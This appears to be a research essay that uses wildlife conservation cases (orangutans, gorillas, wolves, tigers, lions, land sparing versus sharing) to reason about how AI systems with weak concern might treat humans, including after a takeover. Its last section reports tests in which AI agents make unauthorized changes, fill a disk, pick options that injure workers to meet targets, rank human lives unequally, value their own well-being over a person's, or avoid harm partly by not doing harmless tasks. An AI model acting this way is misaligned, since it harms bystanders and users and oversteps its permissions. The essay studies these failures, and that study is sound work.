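*Population status of Sumatran and Tapanuli orangutans*, published by Hadi, Siregar and colleagues in June 2026, reports the first survey of the whole Sumatran range in a decade. Orangutans are hard to see, so surveyors counted their nests along 208 lines through the forest, each about a kilometre long. To estimate the density of orangutans, they divided the density of nests by the product of three numbers: the share of orangutans that build nests (0.89), the nests each one builds a day (1.8), and the number of days a nest lasts. In lowland forest where nests last 194 days, there are about 0.89 × 1.8 × 194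 = 311 standing nests per orangutan.

The team estimated that 11,694 Sumatran orangutans remain, with a 95% confidence interval of 10,949–12,518. To compare fairly with 2011, they applied the same conversion to the same area in both periods and found that the population had fallen from 13,846 to 11,146, or 19.5%. Over those years, the species' range lost only 4.7% of its forest. Clearing also slowed, from an average of 8,761 hectares a year in 2011–2016 to 5,976 in 2017–2023 (these figures include the range of the Tapanuli orangutan, a separate species farther south). Some of the slowdown may have had little to do with concern for wildlife. *Slowing deforestation in Indonesia follows declining oil palm expansion* links a nationwide fall in clearing to lower palm oil prices and less new planting.

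The worst collapse was at Rawa Tripa, a peat swamp on Sumatra's west coast. People cleared 51% of its forest between 2011 and 2023, mostly for oil palm, and its estimated orangutan population fell from 212 to 52. The second number comes from a model because surveyors could not get permits to enter, but the habitat loss is certain. At the UN's value for cleared peat forest, the 9,412 hectares lost would earn at most $5.7 million a year. Matching that income to save around 160 orangutans would have taken about 70% of the average yearly budget for all of Sumatra's orangutans. All of Tripa's remaining orangutans live on land that Indonesia has designated for non-forest uses.

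Across both Sumatran species, 18% of orangutans (2,204 animals) live outside protected forest. The other 82% are not fully safe, because people also cleared thousands of hectares inside the strictest reserves.

Forest loss doesn't explain the whole decline. The forest of Sikulaping lost less than 1% of its trees but 14.5% of its orangutans, and nearby Batu Ardan lost 9% of its trees and 40% of its orangutans. Hadi and colleagues found that forest loss accounted for 76% of the variation in decline between the 11 populations, partly because Tripa was extreme on both measures. Populations with more clearing tended to lose more orangutans, but the 76% is not the share of deaths caused by clearing.

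Killing probably accounts for much of the rest. Earlier research recorded 517 crimes against orangutans on Sumatra between 2007 and 2019, about half of them killings, and most such crimes go undetected. Between 2012 and 2024, officials confiscated 57 orangutans from private owners, and 60% of these were four years old or younger. Taking an infant almost always means killing its mother. Fifteen rescued or captured orangutans had air-rifle wounds, though some of them may also be among the 57 confiscated.

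Orangutan deaths result from both deliberate and incidental harm. A trader who takes an infant wants the animal itself. But clearing forest also drives orangutans into farms and villages, where people shoot them for eating crops, so habitat loss continues to cause deaths after the clearing ends.

The decline could also be smaller than 19.5%. Surveyors found 37% fewer nests per kilometre than in the earlier survey, but they seem to have missed some close to their path, perhaps because they had less time or worse weather. The earlier survey had not covered Sikulaping and Batu Ardan systematically, so the losses there are especially uncertain. Orangutan numbers fell by 18.7% in the Leuser Ecosystem, a large forest region that holds most of the species, and the comparison there is stronger because surveyors reused many of the earlier survey lines.

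### Tapanuli orangutans and the cyclone

The Tapanuli orangutan, which scientists recognized as a species only in 2017, lives mainly in the hills of Batang Toru in northern Sumatra. Hadi and colleagues estimated that 716 remained in three populations separated by farms and roads, with 514 in the largest, the West Block. Orangutan mothers usually wait six to nine years between births, so a population replaces its losses very slowly. Studies suggest that losing even an extra 1% a year would eventually drive the species extinct.

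In November 2025, a cyclone dropped more than half a metre of rain on the West Block in less than a week. *Extreme rainfall further endangers the world's rarest great ape* (Meijaard, Wafiy and colleagues, 2026) uses satellite images to map more than 50,000 landslide and flood scars, covering about 8,300 hectares. According to the University of Queensland's *Multiple threats endanger the world's rarest great ape*, the storm destroyed more forest in six days than people had cleared across Batang Toru between 2000 and 2023.

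The researchers overlaid the landslide scars on a map of orangutan density and estimated that about 58 orangutans (range 18 to 120) had been living in the affected areas. They assumed all 58 had died, which they call a worst case. The news media had reported only one body, but landslides bury bodies, and nobody had yet surveyed the forest. If the estimate is right, the storm killed as many orangutans as the species would lose in about eight years if its annual losses rose by 1% of the population.

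The storm was dangerous because a long history of hunting and clearing had left most Tapanuli orangutans in one block of steep hills. Scientists have since reported another group in a peat swamp about 32 kilometres away. The same storm would hardly have threatened a species with 100,000 members spread across an island. An AI that kept a few hundred humans in one place could likewise satisfy a weak concern for their survival until a fire, disease or mechanical failure killed them all. Keeping several separate groups would take more resources but make losing everyone much less likely.

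An early analysis of the storm estimated that global warming had made extreme rainfall in the region 9–50% heavier. Some of the deaths may therefore be incidental harm from people who burned fuel thousands of kilometres away and had never heard of the species. In response to the disaster, the Indonesian government temporarily halted mining, oil palm and hydropower development in Batang Toru.

### How mountain gorillas recovered

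Mountain gorillas live in two forests that together cover just under 800 square kilometres. One is on the Virunga volcanoes, where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo meet. The other is Bwindi, in Uganda, with a small adjoining reserve in Congo. Censuses counted 604 gorillas in the Virungas in 2015–2016 and 459 around Bwindi in 2018, for a total of 1,063. The Virunga population was about 250 in 1981, so it grew by an average of around 2.5% a year. More thorough searching explains some of the later increase, but not most of it. In 2018 the IUCN moved mountain gorillas from critically endangered to endangered.

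Gorillas had earlier lost land to farming, much as orangutans have. In the late 1960s, Rwanda gave about 10,000 hectares of its gorilla park to farmers growing pyrethrum, a daisy that yields an insecticide. A decade later, officials proposed clearing another 5,000 hectares for cattle. The American biologists Bill Weber and Amy Vedder helped persuade them that gorilla tourism could earn more.

The gorillas also receive unusually close care. Rangers and trackers find many of the groups every day and remove snares, and vets treat sick or injured animals in the forest. Three governments and several charities share the expense, so the total is hard to compare with orangutan budgets.

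In *Extreme conservation leads to recovery of the Virunga mountain gorillas*, Robbins and colleagues (2011) compared gorillas that had grown used to people, and so received daily protection and veterinary treatment, with gorillas in the same mountains that had only ordinary patrols. Between 1967 and 2008, the first population grew by 4.1% a year and the second shrank by 0.7% a year. Veterinary care could explain up to 40% of the difference, and better protection from poachers probably explains most of the rest. The two populations may have differed in other ways, such as how close they lived to poachers, but comparing them is more informative than comparing gorillas with orangutans because the species and the mountains are the same.

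Tourism pays for much of this. In 2017 Rwanda raised the price of a permit to $1,500. Each permit buys one person an hour with a gorilla family, in a group of up to eight. A family with visitors every day could bring in up to 8 × $1,500 × 365 = $4.4 million a year, which equals the profit from about 69 square kilometres of Sabah's best oil palm land. Three such families could bring in more than the profit from 160 square kilometres of that land, the area of Rwanda's whole gorilla park, though the park's volcanoes are too cold for oil palm. The actual net income is lower because some permits go unsold, and guides and rangers have to be paid.

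This income changes the threshold calculation. A government that earns money from gorillas may protect them even if it doesn't value their survival for its own sake, just as a fruit grower keeps bees. When the pandemic stopped tourism in 2020, the gorillas' protection depended on financial reserves, donations and people who cared about them for other reasons.

### Why the outcomes differed

Money doesn't fully explain why the two apes fared differently. Sabah spent eight times as much per square kilometre as Kalimantan, yet the estimated density of orangutans fell by 18% in Sabah and 21% in Kalimantan. The two regions faced different threats, so the extra money may still have helped, but the comparison suggests that spending several times more is not enough when the total is still far below what the land can earn.

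Range size probably matters more. All wild mountain gorillas live in an area less than 0.25% the size of the orangutan habitat that Santika's figures imply. Teams can visit gorilla families every day because the families are large and live mostly on the ground. Orangutans spend much of their time alone in the treetops, and guarding each one daily across Borneo and Sumatra would be far too expensive. Mountain gorillas also breed faster, with about four years between births, so they recover sooner from the same number of deaths.

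The land around the gorilla parks is fertile and crowded, so the gorillas survived even though people wanted their forest. Some of the losses from protecting it fell on the Batwa, who lived in Bwindi by hunting and gathering until Uganda made it a national park in 1991 and evicted them. The parks are small enough for three governments to enforce their boundaries, and the gorillas earn money for the officials who decide what happens to the land. In Borneo, the profit from clearing forest goes to whoever holds title to the land, while most of the people who want to save orangutans live elsewhere and own none of it.

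Two cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most, because the apes differ in all of them. Conservationists also often tell the gorilla story because it went well, and both species are far more popular than most threatened animals. The cases can still rule out some simple claims. Mountain gorillas show that a powerful species can let a weaker one increase on land it would otherwise farm. Orangutans show that a species can keep declining even when people who care about it spend a billion dollars on conserving it.

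The population of Grauer's gorilla, the mountain gorilla's closest relative, has fallen steeply since the 1990s, which makes the mountain gorilla's success look less typical. It fell even though people who admire one kind of gorilla would presumably admire the other. Grauer's gorilla lives across a much larger area of eastern Congo, where war and mining have made protection difficult and few tourists go.

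## Separation and coexistence compared, for wildlife and for humans

Mountain gorillas recovered inside parks that farmers may not enter, while wolves in Europe have recovered on land where people farm, hunt and drive to work. An agent with a weak concern for humans would have a similar choice between separation and coexistence. Ecologists have compared the two most carefully on farmland, where they call separation land sparing and coexistence land sharing.

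### How the farming model works

Farmers can keep hedges and old trees in their fields and use fewer pesticides, which helps some species but usually lowers the harvest. Or they can grow as much as possible on part of the land and leave the rest wild. Green, Cornell and colleagues (2005), in *Farming and the fate of wild nature*, showed how to compare the two. Ecologists first fix how much food a district must produce, because a layout that grows less food pushes farming elsewhere. They then count how many individuals of a species live per square kilometre at each yield, from zero in wild habitat to the highest farmers can sustain. These counts, plotted against yield, form the species' density–yield curve.

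Suppose a district of 100 square kilometres must produce 50,000 tonnes of grain a year, and farmers can harvest up to 10 tonnes a hectare. Two species each have 20 animals per square kilometre in wild habitat and none on land farmed at the maximum yield. At a yield of y tonnes a hectare, the first species has a density of 20(1 − y/10)², which falls steeply as soon as farming begins (a convex curve). The second has a density of 20(1 − (y/10)²), which falls only slightly under light farming and steeply under intensive farming (a concave curve). Before farming, the district held 2,000 animals of each species.

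| Layout | Area farmed | Yield per hectare | Animals left, convex species | Animals left, concave species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing | 50 km² | 10 tonnes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Intermediate | 62.5 km² | 8 tonnes | 800 | 1,200 |
| Sharing | 100 km² | 5 tonnes | 500 | 1,500 |

The general rule follows from a little algebra. Let d(y) be the species' density at yield y, and let p be the output the district needs, averaged over all its land (5 tonnes a hectare here). Farmers then use a share p/y of the district, and the average density across the whole district is

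(1 − p/y)d(0) + (p/y)d(y) = d(0) − p × [d(0) − d(y)]/y.

When density is measured per square kilometre and yield in tonnes per hectare, the last fraction is the number of animals the district loses for every 100 tonnes of food, so the best layout minimises it. The fraction equals 4 − 0.2y for the convex species, which falls as yields rise, and 0.2y for the concave species, which increases with yield. Meunier (2019) restates the model in economic terms and reaches the same rule, that convex curves favour sparing and concave curves favour sharing.

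The result also depends on how much food people want. If the district had to produce 90,000 tonnes, sharing would mean farming everywhere at 9 tonnes a hectare. Sharing would then keep 380 animals of the concave species, compared with 200 under sparing, so its advantage would shrink from 500 animals to 180.

### What the field studies found

Ben Phalan and colleagues first tested the model on a large scale in 2011, with birds and trees in south-western Ghana and northern India. They measured crop yields and the density of each species in forest, on mixed farmland and on intensive farms. Farming harmed more species than it helped. Sparing was the better strategy for more species of both birds and trees in both countries, at current and expected future levels of food production.

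Phalan (2018) recounts in *What Have We Learned from the Land Sparing-sharing Model?* that researchers have since repeated the exercise in Uganda, Kazakhstan, Colombia, Mexico and the grasslands of Brazil and Uruguay. The chocolate-backed kingfisher is typical of the species they studied, in that even the most varied mix of trees and crops is a poor substitute for its native forest. Phalan suggests that most species are rare and specialized, so that even clearing undergrowth to plant coffee removes something they need.

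*Sustainable high-yield farming is essential for bending the curve of biodiversity loss* (Balmford, Bateman and colleagues, 2025) combines results for 1,766 species. Most would have their largest populations under land sparing, and the advantage was greater for threatened species and those with small ranges. Europe is a partial exception because many of its species now depend on traditional, low-yield farmland. The best layout there includes a third zone of this farmland, which requires still higher yields on most of the remaining farmland.

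Other field studies have reached more mixed conclusions. Balmford and colleagues set them aside because they count species instead of individuals, leave out wild habitat or the most intensive farms, or compare layouts that produce different amounts of food. These are sound reasons. For example, a species can lose 99% of its animals at a site and still be counted as present. But several of the people who set these standards also developed the model and ran many of the studies that meet them, so more tests by outsiders would help. A newer global analysis, *Geography and availability of natural habitat determine whether cropland intensification or expansion is more detrimental to biodiversity*, finds no single answer that holds everywhere.

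### When spared land is not spared

The model compares what different layouts would achieve if people carried them out. Beillouin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond yields*, object that in practice illegal loggers, roads and growing towns often reach the spared land. In the worked example, sparing keeps 1,000 of the convex species only if all 50 square kilometres of wild habitat survive. If people destroy more than half of it, sharing would have been better.

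Balmford, Green and colleagues (2018), in *How imperfect can land sparing be before land sharing is more favourable*, calculated the break-even point between sparing and sharing for the species in Ghana and India. Sparing could fall well short of the ideal and still do better if at least 28% of the land that farming no longer needed went to conservation, or if the spared habitat was at least 29% as good as the habitat in the surveys.

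Higher yields can also encourage clearing, because each new field earns more. If yields double and output stays the same, farmers need only half their land. If they give up only a quarter of their land, half the possible saving is lost, which economists call a rebound of 50%. A rebound above 100% means the farmed area grows. Beillouin and colleagues think advocates of sparing underestimate this danger. In a reply, *Why a nuanced, pragmatic focus on yields is essential*, Balmford's team agrees that rebound is widespread but maintains that rebounds above 100% are rare in farming. The team's earlier review put the break-even point at a rebound of about 70%, which is nearly equivalent to the 28% threshold.

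The Green Revolution, which spread high-yield wheat and rice from the 1960s, is a discouraging precedent. Norman Borlaug, the plant scientist most associated with it, believed that higher yields had saved about 560 million hectares from farming. Phalan cites a later estimate of about 20 million, only 2 million of them forest. The total is under 4% of Borlaug's figure, but this percentage isn't directly comparable with the 28% threshold, because Borlaug assumed that people would otherwise have grown the same amount of food at the old yields. Much of the gain actually went into more and cheaper food.

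Land sparing works better when somebody ties higher yields to protection or raises them on land away from the forest. In Malawi, farmers who got help to grow more maize slowed their clearing, but those who got coupons for tobacco did not. When lowland rice farmers on the Philippine island of Palawan got irrigation, upland farmers came down to work in their fields and cleared less forest in the hills.

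Another objection is that animals cut off in separate reserves may be unable to find mates or follow a changing climate, and that wildlife-friendly farmland might help them move between reserves. Phalan replies that the animals that most need help are often the least able to use such farmland. Two-toed sloths travel through shaded cocoa farms, but the more specialized three-toed sloths don't, and depend on continuous forest or strips of trees along rivers. Large blocks of wild habitat also make the gaps smaller. This is a good answer for sloths, but the original model doesn't include movement, so its curves can't show how much isolation matters for other species.

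### Wolves and tigers among people

Most species in the farming studies are harmless, but large predators can be dangerous, and their numbers depend more on whether people tolerate them than on whether the land can feed them. In 2014 Guillaume Chapron and colleagues reported that about a third of mainland Europe had at least one species of large carnivore, and that most populations were stable or growing. Many of the animals lived outside reserves.

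Wolves have continued to spread in Europe. Di Bernardi, Chapron and colleagues (2025), in *Continuing recovery of wolves in Europe*, estimate that at least 21,500 lived there by 2022, up from 12,000 a decade earlier. (They call this a 58% increase, which fits the European Union's 19,000 wolves better than the continental total.) Germany had one pack in 2000 and 184 in 2022.

People in the EU share this land with 279 million farm animals. Wolves kill about 56,000 of them a year, or one in 5,000. European governments pay €17 million a year in compensation, which is about four cents for each EU resident and a millionth of the EU's economic output. On that measure, coexistence with wolves costs very little. But the figure leaves out fences, guard dogs, monitoring and unpaid work, and the losses fall on a small number of herders, some of whom are seriously affected.

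The amount of damage does not predict how angry people will be. In parts of Spain and Albania, many people accept that wolves will take some horses, whereas in Sweden the loss of about ten hunting dogs a year causes bitter conflict. Compensation can also give herders a reason to tolerate predators. *Use of European Funds and Ex Post Evaluation of Prevention Measures* reports that Sweden pays Sámi reindeer herders based on how many large carnivores live or breed in their area. A herder who prevents attacks still receives the full payment.

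Wolves were also lucky that people were leaving the countryside, forests were growing back and deer were plentiful, so they returned partly to land that people wanted less than before. *Trans-Boundary Edge Effects in the Western Carpathians* also lists political stability and the rule of law among the reasons for the recovery of Europe's large carnivores.

Once wolves had recovered, governments began to reduce their protection. In June 2025 the EU moved them from its list of strictly protected species to one that permits regulated hunting. A survey of 10,807 residents found that *Europeans support large carnivore recovery while opposing both further population growth* and hunting. These wishes are hard to satisfy together, because a healthy population that nobody hunts will usually grow. Norway already holds its wolf population to a very low target. An AI with weak concern for humans might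 likewise be content for them to exist but unwilling to let their numbers rise.

India has more than 3,600 tigers, about three-quarters of the world's total. Jhala et al. (2025), in *Tiger recovery amid people and poverty*, report that the area tigers occupy there has grown by 30% in two decades, to about 138,200 square kilometres. About a quarter of that area is protected, with plenty of prey and no human residents. From there, tigers spread into connected land they share with some 60 million people. Jhala and colleagues conclude that separation made coexistence possible, since the reserves keep producing tigers even if some die outside.

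Tigers kill about 35 people a year in India, according to Pesquisa FAPESP. If all the victims lived in the shared area, each resident's risk of being killed by a tiger would be about one in 1.7 million a year. The villagers who bear that risk are seldom the people who gain most from tigers. The reserves without residents also harmed people, because the government created parts of them by moving villages out.

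In the BBC's *'Key lessons' for conservation as India's tiger population doubles in a decade*, Jhala said that people's attitudes matter more than their numbers, and contrasted India with Malaysia, which is richer and less crowded but has not had the same success. Circumstances matter too. Tigers were missing or died out in areas with armed conflict, poverty or extensive land-use change, and NCBS, an Indian research institute, reports that they were more likely to return where people depended less on the forest.

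The evidence for the expansion is disputed. The ecologist Arjun Gopalaswamy told DW that managers were moving tigers between reserves to relieve their isolation, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that tigers were spreading on their own. Both could be true in different parts of India, but the objection is a reason to treat the 30% figure with caution.

### Fences for lions

In 2013, Craig Packer and colleagues compared lions at 42 sites in 11 African countries. With a yearly budget of $500 per square kilometre, fenced reserves could keep lions at 80% of the density the land could support. Unfenced populations needed more than $2,000 per square kilometre each year to reach half their potential density. They warned that nearly half of the unfenced populations might almost disappear within 20 to 40 years.

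Scott Creel and colleagues replied the same year that most fenced populations were small, that managers often kept them above what the land could support, and that conservation money protected more lions per dollar in unfenced areas. An invented example shows how both sides could be right. A fenced reserve of 500 square kilometres holds 40 lions out of a possible 50, on a yearly budget of $250,000. An unfenced wilderness of 20,000 square kilometres holds 400 out of a possible 2,000, on $1 million. The fenced lions are much closer to their limit, but the wilderness has ten times as many, at a yearly cost of $2,500 per lion instead of $6,250.

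Packer's measure is better for judging whether a particular population is secure, and Creel's is better for deciding how to keep the most lions alive on a limited budget. Fences also do harm that neither measure captures directly, such as blocking the migrations of lions' prey. Fences are most useful where farms already surround a reserve and little migration remains.

### Orangutans under two global plans

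In *Restoring the orangutan in a Whole- or Half-Earth context*, Erik Meijaard and colleagues (2022) asked experts to compare separation and coexistence for the orangutan. Half-Earth, the separation approach, is a proposal to set aside half the planet for nature. Whole Earth, the coexistence approach, rejects that division and seeks fairer ways for people and wildlife to live together everywhere. The team projected how each would affect land use on Borneo between 2021 and 2032 and sent the projections to 63 orangutan specialists, 24 of whom replied.

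According to Mongabay, their answers implied that orangutan numbers would fall by 13% under Half-Earth, by 25% if present trends continued and by more than half under Whole Earth. They predicted growth only if people stopped both habitat loss and unsustainable killing, in which case the population would rise by nearly 150% over a century.

The result for Whole Earth depends heavily on how the team defined it. They assumed that local communities would take over protected areas without a working system of forest management. This resembles what happened after Indonesia's president Suharto fell in 1998, when power passed to local officials and deforestation rose. The sociologist Bram Büscher, whose work the team drew on, objected that Whole Earth calls for regulation and greater equality, not deregulation. The survey is therefore better evidence about what happens when protection collapses than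 about coexistence as its supporters intend it.

The forecast for Half-Earth isn't encouraging either. Meijaard points out that protected areas and timber concessions, which are supposed to remain natural forest, already cover more than half of the areas of Borneo where most orangutans live. Orangutans keep declining there because people don't enforce the rules well enough.

Separation works only if someone enforces the border for as long as the land inside is worth taking, and the area is large enough for the population to survive bad years. Coexistence needs less exclusive land but more tolerance. Either the weaker party must not do too much damage, or those who want it to survive must compensate those who suffer the losses. India's tigers depend on both arrangements, and might lose much of the range they share with people if either failed.

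### A world in three zones

*AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario from the US nonprofit AI Futures Project, includes separation on a planetary scale. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The project presents this as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

In the scenario, the world has three kinds of territory by 2036. Industrial zones contain enormous mines and factories, with robots but no people. Arcologies are huge towers of homes and shops surrounded by nature. Historic and nature preserves, including Paris, New York and Yosemite, cover the other 99% of the world and look much as they did in 2025. Most of the robot economy is moving into space.

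*The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, a critique on LessWrong, asks how this would come about, given that protected areas cover only about 18% of land today. People might gradually choose to move to the arcologies, but the buildings and footpaths they left would decay without maintenance. If planners moved people out instead, somebody would have to decide whose neighbourhood became a warehouse and what to do about residents who refused to leave. A market in preservation might protect mainly the places where rich people live.

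The commenters disagreed about how hard this would be. One proposed "more AI" for upkeep, which is reasonable if robots are as plentiful as in the scenario. Another thought inhabited areas were already close to being preserves, because zoning laws slow building there. The critic replied that the scenario relies on property rights to protect people during the transition, yet encourages developers to put arcologies where planning law is weak.

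One commenter expected early superintelligent AI to need at most 1% of the planet's surface, and probably ten to ten thousand times less. If so, land would not be scarce, at least while humans could still overrule AI. In the scenario, people still control AI in 2036 and can enforce the zones by law, so we can infer little from the preserves about what would happen after an AI takeover, when the AIs would draw the boundaries.

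Confining industry to 1% of the Earth's surface also would not confine all of its effects. Suppose it ran on nuclear power and gave off ten times as much heat per square metre as the Earth receives from the Sun on average. This would increase the planet's total heat input by about 10% and warm the whole planet, including the preserves, by roughly 7°C. Moving industry into space would avoid this, and solar power would add much less heat. But if industry stayed on Earth, the people in the preserves would need a limit on its total output as well as on its area.

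A habitat reserve faces the same problem when a farmer upstream drains its river. In the farming model, the density of animals on a plot depends only on that plot's yield, so the model leaves out such effects.

### Being priced out

If people stay in the same economy as AI systems, they might lose what they need through ordinary buying and selling. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz discuss this danger in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017). Machines that replace workers can push wages down, while demand from the machines pushes up the price of things in limited supply, such as land and energy. Eventually, people living on wages might not be able to afford what they need to survive.

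Suppose it takes 0.2 hectares to grow one person's food, and farmers rent land for $500 a hectare each year, so the rent on that person's share is $100. An AI company that wants land for power plants then offers $50,000 a hectare, which raises the rent on that share to $10,000. Someone who owns 0.2 hectares can go on growing food there. But if a machine can do a worker's job for $3,000 a year, no employer will pay a person much more, so someone who lives on wages may starve even though nobody has stolen anything or broken a contract.

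This would happen on a large scale only if AI took up a large share of the world's farmland, or of another necessity such as energy. If demand from AI covered less than 1% of the land, most fields would still earn more from food than an AI company could offer for them, and rents would rise much less. The argument therefore applies mainly to an economy that keeps growing on Earth, like the one in Critch and Tsimerman's story about machines outbidding farmers.

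The same rise in prices would make landowners and the owners of AI companies very rich. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that governments could tax these gains and pay the people who lose out. The payments would in effect be compensation for coexistence, like those made for living alongside wolves, except that they would go to the weaker party. This plan would work only while governments could still collect the tax.

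A government could also set aside enough farmland to feed its population and forbid anyone to sell or convert it. That would create a reserve inside a shared economy, much as India keeps protected areas inside a wider landscape where tigers live among people. The landowners might object, since the ban would stop them from leasing the land for a hundred times the farm rent.

### Sharing the same law

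Some people hope that AIs would respect human property because the AIs would need property law themselves. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argues that sharing laws with future robots matters more than sharing values with them. If robots use the same legal system to keep the peace with one another, taking human property could weaken the rules that protect their own. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, similarly proposes letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue, so that they have more to gain from peaceful trade and more to lose from conflict.

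A shared system of property law could protect people even from an AI that gave them no weight. This depends on there being several AIs that cannot easily defeat one another, because a single AI in control of everything would need no courts. The AIs must also be unable to separate human property rights from their own. Courts have made such distinctions before. In 1823 the US Supreme Court held that Native American nations had only a right to occupy their land, which the government could end by purchase or conquest. Settlers held secure titles under the same legal system, and the weaker rights of Native Americans did not make settlers trust their own titles less.

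Sharing a legal system with indifferent optimizers would not stop people from being priced out. A court that enforced every contract would also enforce the sale of a district's last farm. For property rights to keep people alive, they would need to own enough at the start and avoid selling it all.

### How far the wildlife findings apply to humans

The farming model assumes that a fixed amount of food must be produced, so higher yields leave more land unused. A powerful AI might not have a fixed target. If it always had a use for more energy or computation, better technology would not by itself free any land for humans, and might lead the AI to expand faster.

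The human curve also has a different shape. Most species in the studies decline as soon as farming begins, but human numbers have grown with farms, roads and factories, and would fall only if industry became so dense that it left too little food, clean air or space. A curve that rises and then collapses favours coexistence while total output is low. If an AI wanted more output than it could get at an intensity people could live with, separation would keep more people alive, provided the AI also controlled heat and pollution. The finding that sparing is best for most forest birds therefore doesn't show that humans would be better off in a reserve from the start.

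The model also measures only population size. A reserve might keep more people alive than coexistence would, even if most of them would never have chosen to live there.

Unlike animals, people can bargain, own land and go to court, but these abilities help most before the other side becomes overwhelmingly stronger. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty that reserved the Black Hills, in what is now South Dakota, for the Sioux. The treaty barred the government from taking any of the reservation unless three-quarters of the adult men agreed. An army expedition found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the hills in 1877 with signatures from about a tenth of the men.

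The Sioux had a written border, a legal title and leaders who understood what they were losing. They then fought the case in court for decades, and in 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million. They have refused the money because they want the land back.

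## Tests and incidents: how present AI systems treat bystanders

A reserve or a treaty works only while the stronger party has some concern for the weaker one. Nobody can measure how much concern a future AI would have for humans, but researchers can observe what present systems do when a task conflicts with other people's interests.

The earliest tests used simple simulated worlds. In 2017, for example, researchers at DeepMind built a small grid in which the quickest route to the goal involved pushing a box into a corner where nobody could get it out. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal learned to take that route.

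### Damage outside the task

Researchers now test language-model agents that can operate office software or a web browser for a user. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test of 11 models on 201 office-style tasks. The models achieved the goal in 89.2% of runs, but in 15.2% of all runs they changed something they had no permission to change. Much of this happened on tasks with ambiguous instructions, where models often went ahead instead of asking what the user meant. On the 156 clear tasks, 4.1% of successful runs still included unauthorized changes.

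Some of this damage looks like carelessness. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of longer computer tasks, an agent noticed that only about 398 megabytes of disk space remained, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio files and filled the disk. This helps nobody, like a farmer's fire that escapes into the forest, and the agent could have avoided it by asking first.

An agent may overlook a danger or disregard it. *SEAM* (2026) found that some agents had the relevant safety knowledge but did not connect it with what was on their screens. Even when told about the danger, two agents designed for operating computers took the harmful action 71.6% and 50.7% of the time, which suggests that overlooking it was not the only problem. Proprietary models did far less harm, but three of the five did so partly by not acting, completing only 24.2–65.5% of the harmless versions of the same tasks.

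These results provide more evidence about carelessness than about concern for strangers. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, points out that safety tests generally check for harm to the user who gives the instructions and seldom for harm to people who never deal with the agent.

### When meeting a target hurts people

In *ManagerBench*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2025) gave each model the role of a manager with a target, such as raising crop yields. The model had to choose between an option that met the target but hurt people, for instance by causing minor injuries to farm workers, and one that hurt nobody but performed worse. The scenarios also added pressures that a human manager might face: the harm was statistically small and hard to trace, competitors were already doing the same, and missing the target could get the model shut down.

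A model could do well on such a test by avoiding anything that sounded harmful, so the team wrote a second set of scenarios in which meeting the target damaged only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture. They also repeated the tests with an added instruction along the lines of "Make sure that you achieve your goal. Nothing else matters".

| Model | Chose not to hurt people | Met the target when only objects were at risk | Chose not to hurt people when told nothing else mattered |
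|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 7% | 98% | 1% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 21% | 97% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 97% | 9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 56% | 85% | 1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87% | 44% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 13% | 90% |

Claude Sonnet 4 protected people most reliably, but its caution was not specific to people, since it also failed to meet the target in 87% of the cases where only objects were at risk. GPT-4o hurt people more often than not, but it almost never gave up the target to save an object, so the caution it did show seems to have been specific to people.

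All the models became more careful when the harmful option affected 15% of people instead of 5%, but they responded differently to the size of the benefit. GPT-4o, Gemini and the Qwen models became more willing to hurt people when the benefit rose from 10% to 50%, as we would expect of an agent weighing one aim against another. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly responded to the increase. Their behavior looks more like following a rule against harm.

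The models that chose harmful options could identify them as harmful. Simhi and colleagues asked people and models to rate the same choices on a seven-point scale, where 1 meant the option that met the target was much more harmful and 4 was neutral. People's ratings averaged 2.1. Qwen-3-8B gave the most severe rating of any model, 1.1, but still chose the harmless option only 7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the mildest rating, 3.0, and avoided harm most often.

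Language models wrote the scenarios, and the two-option format prevented a model from proposing a third solution, as a real manager might. The instruction that nothing else matters also changes the task, so a model that obeys it may simply be doing what its user asked. Every model in the table is now more than a year old.

A low score on ManagerBench doesn't rule out weak concern. Sparing people in these scenarios meant giving up a gain of 10% or 50%, whereas Greenblatt estimates that an AI could keep humans alive using less than a billionth of its resources. A model that would injure workers for a 10% gain might not do so for a gain of a billionth. None of the results here involve a sacrifice near that small.

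### Exchange rates between lives

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to infer what models value without giving them a task. They described two possible states of the world from a set of 500 and asked which one the model preferred, accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question repeatedly and swapped the order of the options. Among the 23 models tested, the larger ones gave more consistent answers.

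The team then gave each outcome an average value, μ, and a spread, σ, so that the chance of a model choosing x over y was as close as possible to

Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If x has an average value of 1, y has an average value of 0, and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

To compare quantities, such as numbers of lives in different countries, they fitted a curve for each:

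U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the quantity, and a and b are constants. Two quantities are worth the same to the model when their curves give the same value. Suppose a is 1 for both Japanese and American lives, and b is 2.3 higher for Japanese ones. One Japanese life is then worth e²·³, or about 10, American lives. That is roughly the exchange rate Mazeika and colleagues reported for GPT-4o. They also found that GPT-4o valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

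These rates depend heavily on whether the test forces the model to choose. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), GPT-4o valued lives in different countries equally when the scale included a neutral answer, and ranked the countries only when the scale had none. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that when 24 models could answer that they had no preference or that it depended, they did so in 48.2–100% of cases, depending on the model. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), a model's ranking of countries also changes with its deployment setting.

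So the ten-to-one rate is weak evidence that GPT-4o would let Americans die to save fewer Japanese people. But a neutral answer is not necessarily more revealing, because a model may have learned to say all lives are equal and still favour some people when it has to choose.

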